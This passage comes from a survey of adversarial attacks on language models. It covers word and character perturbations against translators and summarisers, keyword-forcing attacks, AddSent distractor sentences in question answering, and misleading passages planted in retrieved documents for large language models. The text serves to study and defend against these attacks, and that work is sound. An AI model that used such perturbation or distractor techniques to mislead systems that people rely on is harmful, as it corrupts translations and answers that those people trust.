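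Protection against the attack itself hardly improved. By human count, the share of sentences with an error fell from 72% to 70%, a difference of one sentence in the sample of 50, and the share of wrong attachments fell from 18.3% to 17.0%. Han and colleagues report p-values around $10^{-20}$ for the improvement, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling the 50 sentences, but resampling doesn't make a one-sentence difference strong evidence.

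Retraining helped Wang and colleagues much more than it helped Han and colleagues. They generated altered versions of the whole training set and reused the original human annotation, because their constraints were meant to preserve the parse tree. Retraining reduced their attack's success rate against a Deep Biaffine parser with RoBERTa embeddings from 46.1% to 29.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. They also used far more examples than Han and colleagues, so better labels may not fully explain the difference.

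### How far the reference method extends

Han and colleagues believe that their framework could be used for other structured tasks, such as translation and semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal query or command, but their evidence comes only from the two English tasks. They did show that the victim and reference models can swap roles. When one of the former references became the victim and Deep Biaffine became a reference, the generator reached 80.1% on the automatic measure. The gradient baseline reached 74.9%, so the generator's lead was much smaller than before.

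The method depends on having two reference models that are accurate and unlike each other. When Han and colleagues instead used two copies of the victim's design, trained from different random starting points, the share of sentences in which people counted errors fell from 72% to 64%. It fell to 62% when the references resembled each other but not the victim. These differences amount to only four or five sentences in 50, but they are in the expected direction, because similar parsers tend to make the same mistakes and then agree on a wrong tree.

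Wang and colleagues provide some independent support for relying on dissimilar models. They took altered sentences made to fool one parser and tested them on others. The original target was a Deep Biaffine parser with GloVe embeddings, an older type that gives each word one fixed vector, and the sentences fooled it 55.3% of the time. They fooled the same design trained from another random start 45.0% of the time, and versions with other embeddings only 25 to 28% of the time. A reference parser with different embeddings will therefore often get a sentence right when the victim gets it wrong.

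English parsing and part-of-speech tagging have unusually many good reference models. Researchers have worked on both tasks for decades, and parsers and taggers with quite different designs have reached high accuracy on the same annotated newspaper text. A new task, or a language with little annotated data, may have one good model or none. Where two good references do exist, a defender could run them alongside the victim model and flag disagreements, so the attack is less of a threat in the cases where it is easiest to build.

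The method also requires agreement to be a sign of correctness, so it suits translation poorly, because two competent translators often produce different sentences. Even if B and C choose the same wording, A's different wording may be correct. Semantic parsing is closer to syntactic parsing, but two formal queries can still look different and return the same answer. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021) had to begin by defining an adversarial example for that task. A general framework would still need such a definition, and a suitable $f$, for each new task.

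In *SHARP*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022) replaced the earlier trained generator with a direct search over altered sentences, guided by fluency, preservation of meaning and effect on the victim model. They compared beam search, which keeps the best few candidates at each step, with a random sampling method and a hybrid of the two. *SHARP* reports stronger attacks than its predecessors, but it again covers only part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, so it adds no evidence for the claim about other structured tasks.

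Some later attacks avoid the need for references by choosing a narrower target. *PiMRef* (2025) presents a phishing email detector that contains an entity tagger for identities and action phrases, and tests the tagger with two attacks from classification. DeepWordBug put typos into the entity itself, and BAE, which is based on BERT, inserted a word just before it. The test measured only whether the tagger still recognised that entity, and excluded cases where BAE found no sensible word to insert. A misspelt company name in a phishing email still refers to the company, so the correct tag was known in advance for the typo attack.

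## What counts as a successful attack when the output is a text?

As the swap of "Boston" for "Austin" showed, a translator can be wrong because its output stays the same. In October 2020, someone reported that Google Translate gave the same Chinese sentence, meaning that Biden had won, for both "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the pair as an example of an attack in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*.

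Merely changing the output is also a weak goal. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) set this goal aside in *Seq2Sick* because their attack can easily change a translation or summary every time, and the changed word may be as unimportant as "the". They also report that HotFlip changed 98.8% of translations and 76.24% of summaries by editing one word.

For an altered sentence, an annotator can write down the correct tags but not the one correct translation or summary, because there are many.

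### Keep the meaning of the source, destroy the meaning of the output

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack succeeds if it changes the meaning of the output while preserving the meaning of the source. Because the source keeps its meaning, the original reference translation is still correct, and the attacker can score the new output against it without needing a new reference.

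Let $y$ be the reference translation of a source text $x$, and $f(x)$ the victim's translation. One similarity score, $s_{src}(x, x')$, compares the original source with the altered one. Another, $s_{tgt}$, compares a translation with the reference. Both run from 0 to 1. The relative loss of target score is

$$d_{tgt} = \frac{s_{tgt}(y, f(x)) - s_{tgt}(y, f(x'))}{s_{tgt}(y, f(x))}$$

or zero if the score has not fallen. Michel and colleagues divide by the original score so that they can compare languages. French is easier to translate into English than Czech is, so the French scores start higher and have further to fall. The success of the attack is the sum

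$$S = s_{src}(x, x') + d_{tgt}$$

and the attack succeeds if $S > 1$. This is the same as requiring $d_{tgt} > 1 - s_{src}$, so the output must have lost more than the source did.

Suppose an attacker misspells a word, which leaves a source similarity of 0.90, and the translation score falls from 0.60 to 0.36. The loss is $0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40$, so $S = 1.30$ and the attack succeeds. Now suppose the attacker replaces several words, the source similarity is only 0.55, and the translation score falls by the same amount. Then $S = 0.95$, and the attack fails. Much of the fall could be due to the change in the source. (The numbers in both examples are invented.)

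An unaltered source has $s_{src} = 1$ and $d_{tgt} = 0$, so doing nothing scores exactly 1, and an attack passes if it scores even slightly higher. The sum also lets heavy damage to the output make up for a heavy change to the source. If the score in the second example fell to 0.30 instead of 0.36, $S$ would be 1.05 and the attack would pass, even though the altered source would be no closer to the original. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts, and $S$ only where someone needs a single number.

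The criterion also excludes the election example. The translation did not change, so $d_{tgt}$ is zero and $S$ is below 1, although the error is plain. Because the criterion requires the source to keep its meaning, it does not count cases where a model fails to respond to a real change in meaning.

### Three attacks on a translation model

Michel and colleagues tried the criterion on attacks that replace words one at a time, using gradients. The attacker maximises

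$$L_{adv}(x', y) = \sum_t \log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of the reference. Raising this sum makes the model more likely to get the next word wrong at each step, assuming that it has got all the earlier words right. The three attacks differ only in the replacements they allow:

- The unconstrained attack can use any word in the vocabulary. It turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?" ("building do this?").
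- The nearest-neighbour attack can use only the ten words closest to the original in the model's embedding space. It replaced "Pourquoi" with "interrogez" ("interrogate").
- The typo attack swaps letters inside a word, provided that the result is not in the vocabulary. It produced "Puorquoi".

The attacks made three replacements per sentence in TED talks to be translated from French, German and Czech into English. The table gives the averages for French with two models that treat each word as a unit, an LSTM (an older recurrent design) and a Transformer (the design today's language models build on).

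| Attack | LSTM: source similarity | LSTM: target loss | LSTM: $S$ | Transformer: source similarity | Transformer: target loss | Transformer: $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.979 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.965 |
| Typo | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.088 |

The unconstrained attack damages the translations most, but it damages the sources about as much. Its average $S$ was between 0.93 and 1.01 for every model and language, and only the typo attack scored above 1 for all of them. In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) similarly found that the output of translation models changes in proportion to the change in the input.

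### How well do the similarity scores track meaning?

The scores in the table come from chrF, which counts the short sequences of characters that two texts share. BLEU counts shared sequences of whole words, so a synonym or a different word ending doesn't count as a match. METEOR also matches word stems, synonyms and paraphrases, but it needs resources for each language.

To choose between the three, Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English references and translations. The scale ran from 0 (completely different meaning, or nonsense) to 5 (same meaning, both well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. For the French pairs, the correlation with human ratings was 0.586 for chrF, 0.440 for METEOR and 0.415 for BLEU. For the English pairs, the correlations were 0.497, 0.478 and 0.357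 in the same order, and chrF's lead over METEOR was not statistically significant.

chrF was the best of the three, but its correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. For the typo attack alone, which comes out ahead in the table, the correlation was 0.383, or about 15% of the variation. A typo changes few characters, so chrF may score it higher for that reason alone. Michel and colleagues concede that the nearest-neighbour attack preserves meaning better than the typo attack for Czech and German when METEOR is the source measure. They also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100, but an attacker would need to know how many of the pairs above 78 have the same meaning.

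Both scores are misleading in one of their examples. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". A French reader would understand the misspelt sentence, but its source similarity is only 0.54. $d_{tgt}$ is zero even though the translation lost the month, perhaps because the reference also begins with "This is". Michel and colleagues present this as a failed attack, but it looks like a real error by the model.

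Swapped names are a particular weakness of chrF. *REBEAL* (2026) tests translation metrics on seven kinds of damaged translation and reports a violation rate (lower is better) for each. The rate for chrF was 0.98 for swapped entities and at most 0.06 for each of the other six kinds. An attack that makes a translator name the wrong city could therefore be serious yet barely raise $d_{tgt}$. Replacing "Boston" with "Austin" in the source would likewise lower $s_{src}$ only slightly.

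Metrics trained on human ratings, such as COMET, avoid some of these problems. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that paraphrases and synonyms hardly affect COMET's scores in Indian languages, which makes it useful to an attacker who needs to measure meaning, but it also found limitations when edits changed the meaning. COMET still needs the right reference. It takes the source, the translation and the reference as input, and *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) measured how much each matters on 6,902 examples. Substituting a wrong source lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.84, while a wrong reference lowered it about ten times as much, even though the translation still matched the source. If an attack changes the meaning of the source and the attacker keeps the old reference, COMET will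 mostly penalise a correct translation for not matching that reference.

### Training on the altered sentences

The same mismatch affects training. Michel and colleagues retrained the word-based LSTM on altered French sentences paired with the original references. When they used only altered sentences, training on the unconstrained attack lowered chrF on ordinary text from 55.67 to 53.39, while training on the typo attack left it almost unchanged at 55.60. They suggest that the drop comes from pairs in which the reference no longer translates the source. When they gave original and altered sentences equal weight, the drop almost disappeared, and typo training raised the score slightly, to 55.88.

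Typo training also protected the model against typos. The attack's average $d_{tgt}$ for French fell from 0.236 to 0.157 after training on altered sentences only, and to 0.161 after training on the mixture. After unconstrained training it was 0.257 and 0.249, slightly worse than with no special training. The test favours typo training because it uses the same attack the model trained on, but it still shows that training on larger edits does not automatically protect against smaller ones.

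### Forcing a word into the output, or removing one

Someone attacking a translation system may care less about the overall quality of the translation than about a single word in it, a kind of goal that has no counterpart in classification. In 2017, Facebook's system translated an Arabic phrase for "good morning" as "attack them", and police wrongly arrested the man who had posted it. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) cites this case as a reason to study attacks with a specific goal.

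Ebrahimi and colleagues define two such goals. A controlled attack removes a chosen word from the translation, and a targeted attack replaces it with another chosen word. The attacker uses gradients to rank single-character edits by their effect on that word alone. In one example, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" in a German sentence changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English output.

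An attack that removes a word by reducing the whole translation to gibberish is not much of a success. To exclude this, let $T$ be the model's original translation, $T_{adv}$ its translation after the attack, and $T_p$ the result of a perfect attack, which is $T$ with only the chosen word changed. Ebrahimi and colleagues require

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

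so a higher threshold $\alpha$ demands that more of the sentence stay intact. An attack that turned "feminist" into "ruin" and left the rest alone scored 1.00. Another removed a swear word but disturbed its surroundings, and scored 0.52.

The ratio compares only outputs, so the source is checked by a separate constraint that the attack may not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. Such a change can alter the correct translation. If German "nacht" (night) becomes "nackt" (naked), for example, a translator should write "nude". But the constraint does not guarantee a readable sentence. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the attacker rewrote "Wettbewerb" as "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no reader could recognise. The correct translation of the altered sentence is unknown, so the sentence is not an adversarial example by this report's definition.

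The gap between strong and weak attacks is also wider when the goal is specific. When the aim was only to lower BLEU by inserting a letter in every word, gradient-guided edits reduced the French-to-English score to 4.74 and random edits reduced it to 4.85. When the aim was to remove one word, the guided attack needed 1.9 character changes on average and the random one 7.7. Making the model output a particular word is harder still. Ebrahimi and colleagues had most success when that word was the model's second-ranked prediction for the position, and the success rate was more than ten times lower with the hundredth-ranked.

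Cheng and colleagues let the keyword appear anywhere in the output. At each position $t$, the model gives every word $w$ in its vocabulary a score $z_t^{(w)}$, and the word with the highest score wins. To force in a keyword $k$, the attacker minimises

$$\min_t \; \max\Big\{-\epsilon, \; \max_{w \neq k} z_t^{(w)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

The inner difference is how far the keyword's score falls below the highest score of any other word at position $t$, and the outer minimum picks the position where that gap is smallest. The constant $\epsilon$ sets how far the keyword's score must exceed the others. If there are several keywords, a mask prevents two of them from being assigned to the same position.

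The attacker also has to end up with real words. When Cheng and colleagues optimised the embeddings freely and took the nearest real words only at the end, the keyword attack failed on all 100 sentences they tried. Their method returns to real words after every step and adds a penalty that keeps most words unchanged. The table shows the results for English news summaries, where inputs average 30.1 words, and for English-to-German translation, where they average 11.5.

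| Keywords forced in | Summarisation: success | Summarisation: words changed | Translation: success | Translation: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The attacker had to change almost half the words of the source to get three keywords into a translation. Even with fewer changes, many of the altered sources do not mean the same as the originals. To get "police arrest" into a summary, the attack changed "congolese rebels" to "nordic detectives", and the summariser wrote "nordic police arrest ## in congo", where "##" stands for a number. "Police" is a reasonable summary of "detectives". Cheng and colleagues noticed that the inserted words tend to occur with the keywords in the training data.

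To check that meaning survived, they ran 500 altered sentences through a sentiment classifier, and the label changed for only 2.2%. But a sentence about rebels and one about detectives can easily have the same sentiment, so this is weak evidence that the correct summary stayed the same. They also measured perplexity, which for one summarisation dataset rose from 102 for the originals to 352 with two keywords. Michel and colleagues suggest a better safeguard for this kind of attack, which is to make the source score depend on whether the keyword's translation is absent from the altered source. The check would have to cover related words too, since "detectives" might still get past a check for "police".

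### Attacks on summarisers

*Seq2Sick* also includes a non-overlapping attack, which aims for an output that differs from the original at every position. It succeeded on 84% to 86% of the summaries by changing two or three words of the input. A summary can still reuse words from the original, so long as they appear at different positions. For example, the attack changed "Asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which ends with the same two words.

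Two summaries can also use different words and be equally fair. According to one news sentence, Slobodan Milosevic had ordered most of his army units back to barracks and might thereby avoid a NATO attack. After the attack replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", the summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". This counts as a success, even though the new summary is close in meaning to the second half of the sentence, which was left unchanged.

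A more useful goal for summarisation is an unfaithful summary, one that the source does not support. The attacker can tell that such a summary is wrong without knowing every acceptable one. *FRSUM* (2022) takes this approach, attacking the spans that name entities and judging success from the model's probabilities.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, exploit summarisers' tendency to rely on the opening of a document. They also poison training data, and find that models under attack tend to copy from the source instead of paraphrasing it. In news writing the opening usually holds the main point, so edits there are especially likely to change what a correct summary should contain. When an edit changes the summary, evaluators therefore need to check whether it also changed the meaning of the source,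 as with translation.

### Translating back to check the translation

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the source keep its meaning. Earlier attacks had scored translations of altered sentences against the old reference. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) did this, and describes its examples as meaning-preserving. Zhang and colleagues show how this scoring can mislead, using a Chinese sentence in which supposed synonyms changed "high and new technologies" to "high-level leadership". The model translated the new sentence largely correctly, but the translation's BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86.

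Their alternative is to translate the output back into the source language. Let $b$ be a backward model, from the target language to the source language. The effect of the attack is

$$E(x, x') = \text{sim}\big(x, b(f(x))\big) - \text{sim}\big(x', b(f(x'))\big)$$

where sim is BLEU. The attacker compares the altered source with its own round trip, so no reference is necessary. If the original sentence comes back nearly intact and the altered one comes back garbled, the attack counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues built a search for word swaps around this score and report that the resulting texts also misled the online translators of Baidu and Bing. That is transfer across models, since all of them translate.

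In principle the round trip should catch the election example, because "lost" would come back as "won". But this depends on the measure used to compare the sentences, and BLEU may miss the change. If the backward model returns "John Biden just won the election" in both cases, each input differs from that output by one word ("win" in the ungrammatical original, "lost" in the altered sentence). The two BLEU scores are then equal and $E$ is zero.

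Round-trip translation also involves two models, and the backward model may be the one that makes the mistake. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, give an example in which "huge" was changed to "light" in a Chinese sentence. The victim model translated the changed sentence well, but the backward model garbled the result when translating it back. Zhang and colleagues had tried to limit such cases by fine-tuning the backward model on data like the test set, but Lai and colleagues found that they still occurred.

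Their remedy is a second round trip, which starts from the victim's translation $f(x')$, goes back to the source language and then forward again. A text counts as adversarial if the first round trip goes badly and the second goes well:

$$\frac{\text{sim}\big(y, f(b(y))\big) - \text{sim}\big(f(x'), f(b(f(x')))\big)}{\text{sim}\big(y, f(b(y))\big)} < \gamma$$

If the translation comes back largely unchanged from the second trip, the backward model must have handled it reasonably well, so the victim model probably caused the first failure. In an English-to-French experiment, the filter removed about 10% of the candidates as fakes. A model trained with the remaining examples scored 36.36 BLEU on noisy real-world text, compared with 35.73 without the filter and 35.02 with no adversarial examples.

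The second trip uses the victim model again, so an error there can make the attacker discard a genuine adversarial example, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. Errors can also cancel out. If the victim model copies a word instead of translating it and the backward model does the same, the word comes back unchanged.

Lai and colleagues also needed reference translations for training, so they changed both sides of each sentence pair. When the attack replaced the Chinese word for "support" with the word for "oppose", a language model trained on parallel text made the matching change in the English reference. The edited reference is an estimate of the correct new translation, much as a parse that two reference parsers agree on is an estimate of the correct parse for an altered sentence.

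### Translation by large language models

Recent attacks on translation often aim to build harder tests, because the best systems now get almost the same scores on the standard ones. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) start from real English sentences and alter them using the gradients of a model that predicts how well a text will translate from the source alone. Their stronger method first replaces words and fragments freely to make the text as difficult as possible, then repairs it to make it fluent.

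The method is not designed to preserve meaning. For example, it changed "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" to "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The original reference translations don't fit such texts, so Kalikman and colleagues used metrics that need no references. The average xCOMET score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.82 across five languages and three models. It fell by 0.11 for Gemini-3-Flash, a large language model from Google, and by 0.13 for NLLB, an older dedicated translation model.

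Human raters judged whether the edited texts were still reasonable English. On five-point scales, grammaticality fell from 4.0 to 2.4, and plausibility, the likelihood that such a text would appear online, fell from 4.4 to 2.8, although perplexity had suggested no loss of fluency. Some of the texts have no clear correct translation, such as one saying that certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes. People also rated NLLB's translations, but not those by the large language models. The average rating fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error, so the human ratings are weaker evidence of damage than the automatic scores. Still, the method exposes some definite errors, as when NLLB left out a whole sentence that it had translated correctly before the edit.

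In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2026), a large language model repeatedly queries a translator and revises the source text to make it harder to translate. The difficulty carries over to other translators and languages. The aim is again a difficult and natural text, which doesn't have to keep the meaning of the original.

An attacker can also avoid changing the correct translation by leaving the source text alone and altering the other inputs to a translator built on a language model, which include instructions and sometimes retrieved background material. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) puts errors into the instructions and scores the translations with chrF and COMET. The existing reference translations stay valid, but the output may contain more than a translation. Given a badly misspelt prompt, GPT-4o commented on the typos before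 translating, and a character-overlap measure such as chrF would penalise the comment unless someone removed it.

*Exposing the Cracks* (2025) alters retrieved explanations of meaning and checks the alterations. For one kind of noise, a language model writes the opposite of the correct meaning, and an automatic judge tests whether the two contradict each other. They did in 87% of cases for Russian-to-English translation and 63% for Finnish-to-English. Without this check, a translation model might have seemed robust to the Finnish noise when much of that noise was harmless.

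The *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) returns to human judgement. People create texts, images, audio and video that break leading translation systems, and others review them. Each example has its own rules for what counts as a failure. For the election sentence, one rule might be that the translation must say Biden lost. Such rules accept any correct wording and don't require a full reference translation, but someone has to write them by hand for every example.

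## Why do question answering and inference need attacks of their own?

A natural language inference model reads two sentences, and a question-answering model reads a passage and a question. In both tasks, the correct output depends on how the two texts relate, so a small edit to one text can change the correct output.

The premise "A woman is walking through the park" entails the hypothesis "A woman is walking". If an attacker replaces "walking" with "strolling" in the hypothesis, the correct label changes to neutral, because the woman in the premise may be in a hurry. The same swap in the premise leaves the label unchanged, because anyone who strolls also walks. A constraint that compares each sentence only with its own original can't distinguish the two cases.

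Many supposed synonyms also differ in meaning more than "walking" and "strolling" do. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that a large share of the substitutes produced by four widely used methods break the grammar or change the meaning. One cause is that the methods ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the example of "the whole race of human kind", which becomes "the whole competition of human kind".

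### Adding the same phrase to both sentences

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) inserts phrases instead of replacing words. It uses a parser to find parts of a sentence that can take another modifier. A generative model produces candidate modifiers, and a search keeps those that most reduce the victim model's confidence in the correct label.

That is the whole method for film reviews, but sentence pairs need an extra rule. If the correct label is entailment or paraphrase, the attacker may expand only phrases that occur in both sentences, and must add the same modifier to both. In one example, two questions that are paraphrases of each other both mention "most people". Adding "whom I interviewed" to both leaves them paraphrases, but BERT changed its answer to non-paraphrase. The rule does not apply to pairs with other labels. For instance, adding "despite higher fees" to one of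 two different questions does not make them the same.

Shao and colleagues asked people to label 200 altered texts per task, and compared their answers with the original labels.

| Texts | Question pairs: human accuracy | Film reviews: human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| TextFooler | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| AdvExpander | 80.0% | 84.5% |

TextFooler and AdvExpander preserve the label about equally well on reviews. On question pairs, TextFooler changes it much more often, mostly because it uses poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". TextFooler cuts BERT's accuracy on question pairs to 38.1%, compared with 44.2% for AdvExpander, but some of that difference must come from invalid examples.

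The human check did not cover inference, where the rule can fail to preserve the correct label. "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is running" only if both sentences are about the same man. An attacker following the rule can add "whom I interviewed" to only one sentence, which suggests two different men and makes neutral a better label than contradiction.

### Reordering words to change the answer

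An attacker can also change the meaning on purpose, as long as someone supplies the new label. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) does this for paraphrase identification. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but are not paraphrases. Such pairs are rare in Quora Question Pairs, the standard dataset for the task. Only about 1,000 of its pairs have identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so training on it does little to make a model sensitive to word order.

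To make more of these pairs, a program tags each word or phrase in a sentence by type, such as adjective or location. It then refills the slots with the same words in a different order, using a language model to keep the result fluent. Human annotators correct or reject the new sentence, and five raters judge whether it paraphrases the original. The dataset includes only pairs on which at least four raters agree. The raters were necessary because about a third of the reordered Quora sentences were still paraphrases of the originals.

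A BERT model trained on Quora pairs scored 90.5% on ordinary test pairs and 33.5% on the reordered ones. Only about 31% of the reordered pairs are paraphrases, so it did little better than a model that calls every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 reordered pairs to its training data raised its score on reordered pairs to 85.0% without lowering its score on ordinary ones. A much simpler model, which represents a sentence by its single words and adjacent word pairs, improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%. More examples evidently help only if the model can represent the difference between the sentences.

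### AddSent: a false answer in an extra sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, worked with SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a span of the paragraph. Most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they left the existing sentences alone. Their method, AddSent, appends a new sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it:

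1. Alter the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with nearby words in an embedding space. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Invent a false answer. The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types and looks up a fixed false answer for that type, in this case "Central Park".
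3. Write the distractor. About 50 rules combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people check it. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

The attacker tries the surviving versions on the victim model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

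Let $p$ be the passage, $q$ the question and $s$ the added sentence. A word-substitution attack requires the altered passage to mean the same as $p$. AddSent requires only that

$$g(p + s, q) = g(p, q)$$

so the passage may gain new information as long as the answer to this question stays the same. Embedding neighbours such as "ABC" and "NBC", which spoil a synonym attack, are useful here because they make the new sentence about something else.

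Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models and found that the attack lowered their average F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because the attack selects the worst of up to five versions, which also picks up ordinary mistakes. When the added sentence was instead chosen at random from the approved ones, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged about 47. When the attack misled the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

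Jia and Liang also read 100 of the successful distractors and found one that changed the ground truth. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the sentence still addressed the original question and contradicted its answer. TextFooler changed the ground truth much more often when it altered inference pairs.

Overstability is a model's failure to respond to a change that matters. Synonym attacks exploit the opposite weakness, oversensitivity to changes that don't matter. Overstability also explains why paraphrase models make errors on reordered sentences.

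The AddAny variant drops the grammar requirement and searches for the ten words that most reduce the victim model's performance. It cut the average F1 of four models to 6.7, but it needs the victim model's answer probabilities, and its word sequences transfer between models less well than AddSent's sentences. Sequences built against one model reduced that model's F1 to 7.6 but left the other three between 54 and 61. AddSent sentences selected against the same model reduced its F1 to 27.3 and the others' to between 33 and 40.

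### What a model learns from distractors

Jia and Liang then tested whether training on distractors helps. They ran the first three steps of AddSent on every training example but skipped the human check because of its cost. They trained BiDAF, one of the sixteen models, from scratch on both the original and altered examples, and trained a second copy on the original data alone.

Retraining helped the model on AddSent but helped much less on a modified version of the attack. The retrained model's F1 on AddSent was 70.4, compared with 34.8 for the ordinary model, and it lost less than a point on ordinary questions. Jia and Liang then moved the distractors from the end of the passage to the start and used a different set of false answers, with "Charles Babbage" replacing "Jeff Dean" as the false person. On this version, called AddSentMod, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the ordinary model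 34.3. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

Their test changed the distractor's position and the false answer together, so it could not show which mattered more. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) varied both during training. Its method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random position and draws the false answer from other SQuAD answers of the same type. Wang and Bansal trained a stronger successor to BiDAF on three datasets. Altered examples made up 20% of the data in the two that contained distractors. The table shows F1 scores.

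| Test set | Trained on SQuAD only | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (distractor last) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor first | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Distractor at random position | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod (first, new false answers) | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The model trained on AddSent had mainly learned where the distractor would be. Moving the distractor to the front lowered its score by almost 28 points, and changing the false answers as well lowered it by another five.

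Further training runs support this. When the training distractors always came first, the model scored 79.81 on distractors at the front and 60.22 on distractors at the end. When they always came last, the pattern reversed. In a separate comparison with distractors at random positions, a model trained on a fixed set of false answers scored almost four points lower on AddSentMod than on the same test with familiar answers, while a model trained on varied answers scored less than half a point lower.

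Wang and Bansal also gave the model two extra inputs for each word, marking whether a synonym or antonym of it occurred in the other text. When the training data included varied distractors, these inputs raised F1 on AddSent from 76.95 to 78.91 and recovered most of the small loss on ordinary questions. Without distractors in training, the gain on AddSent was similar, but from a far lower starting point. A third of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent were answers taken from the distractor, and nearly two thirds were on questions it also got wrong without one.

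All four adversarial test sets still use AddSent's rules for altering questions. The results show that a model can learn to handle distractors of this kind wherever they appear, but leave open how it would handle a different kind.

A more recent experiment has the same limitation. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) fine-tuned ELECTRA, a pretrained model from 2020, on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent examples. The share of exactly correct answers on AddSent rose from 68.9% to 88.4%. Adding four other kinds of distractor to the training data lowered it to 86.1%, and they advise practitioners to favour larger models over more varied data. But testing on AddSent favours models trained on AddSent, so these scores don't show whether more varied data helps against other distractors.

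Training on small shifts in the embeddings, without written distractors, has given mixed results. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) attributes its better scores on AddSent largely to generally better reading comprehension, while *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about 5% in F1. A large gain would be surprising, because this training teaches a model to keep its answer under small changes, whereas AddSent exploits a model's insensitivity to such changes.

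### Distractors and large language models

Large language models often answer from retrieved documents, which may contain distractors that nobody planted. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added random documents, irrelevant chat histories and passages written to mislead to eleven benchmarks. The table shows accuracy with and without the misleading passages on two of these benchmarks that require a model to combine several documents.

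| Model | MultihopRAG: clean | MultihopRAG: misleading | MuSiQue: clean | MuSiQue: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |

Of the three models, Gemini-2.5-Pro did best on clean inputs and by far the worst on misleading ones. On SealQA, a third benchmark of the same type, it lost less than two points. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. A language model wrote the misleading passages, and Lee and colleagues filtered out those that would help solve the problem. A passage that made a different answer correct would be a more serious threat to validity than one that helped.

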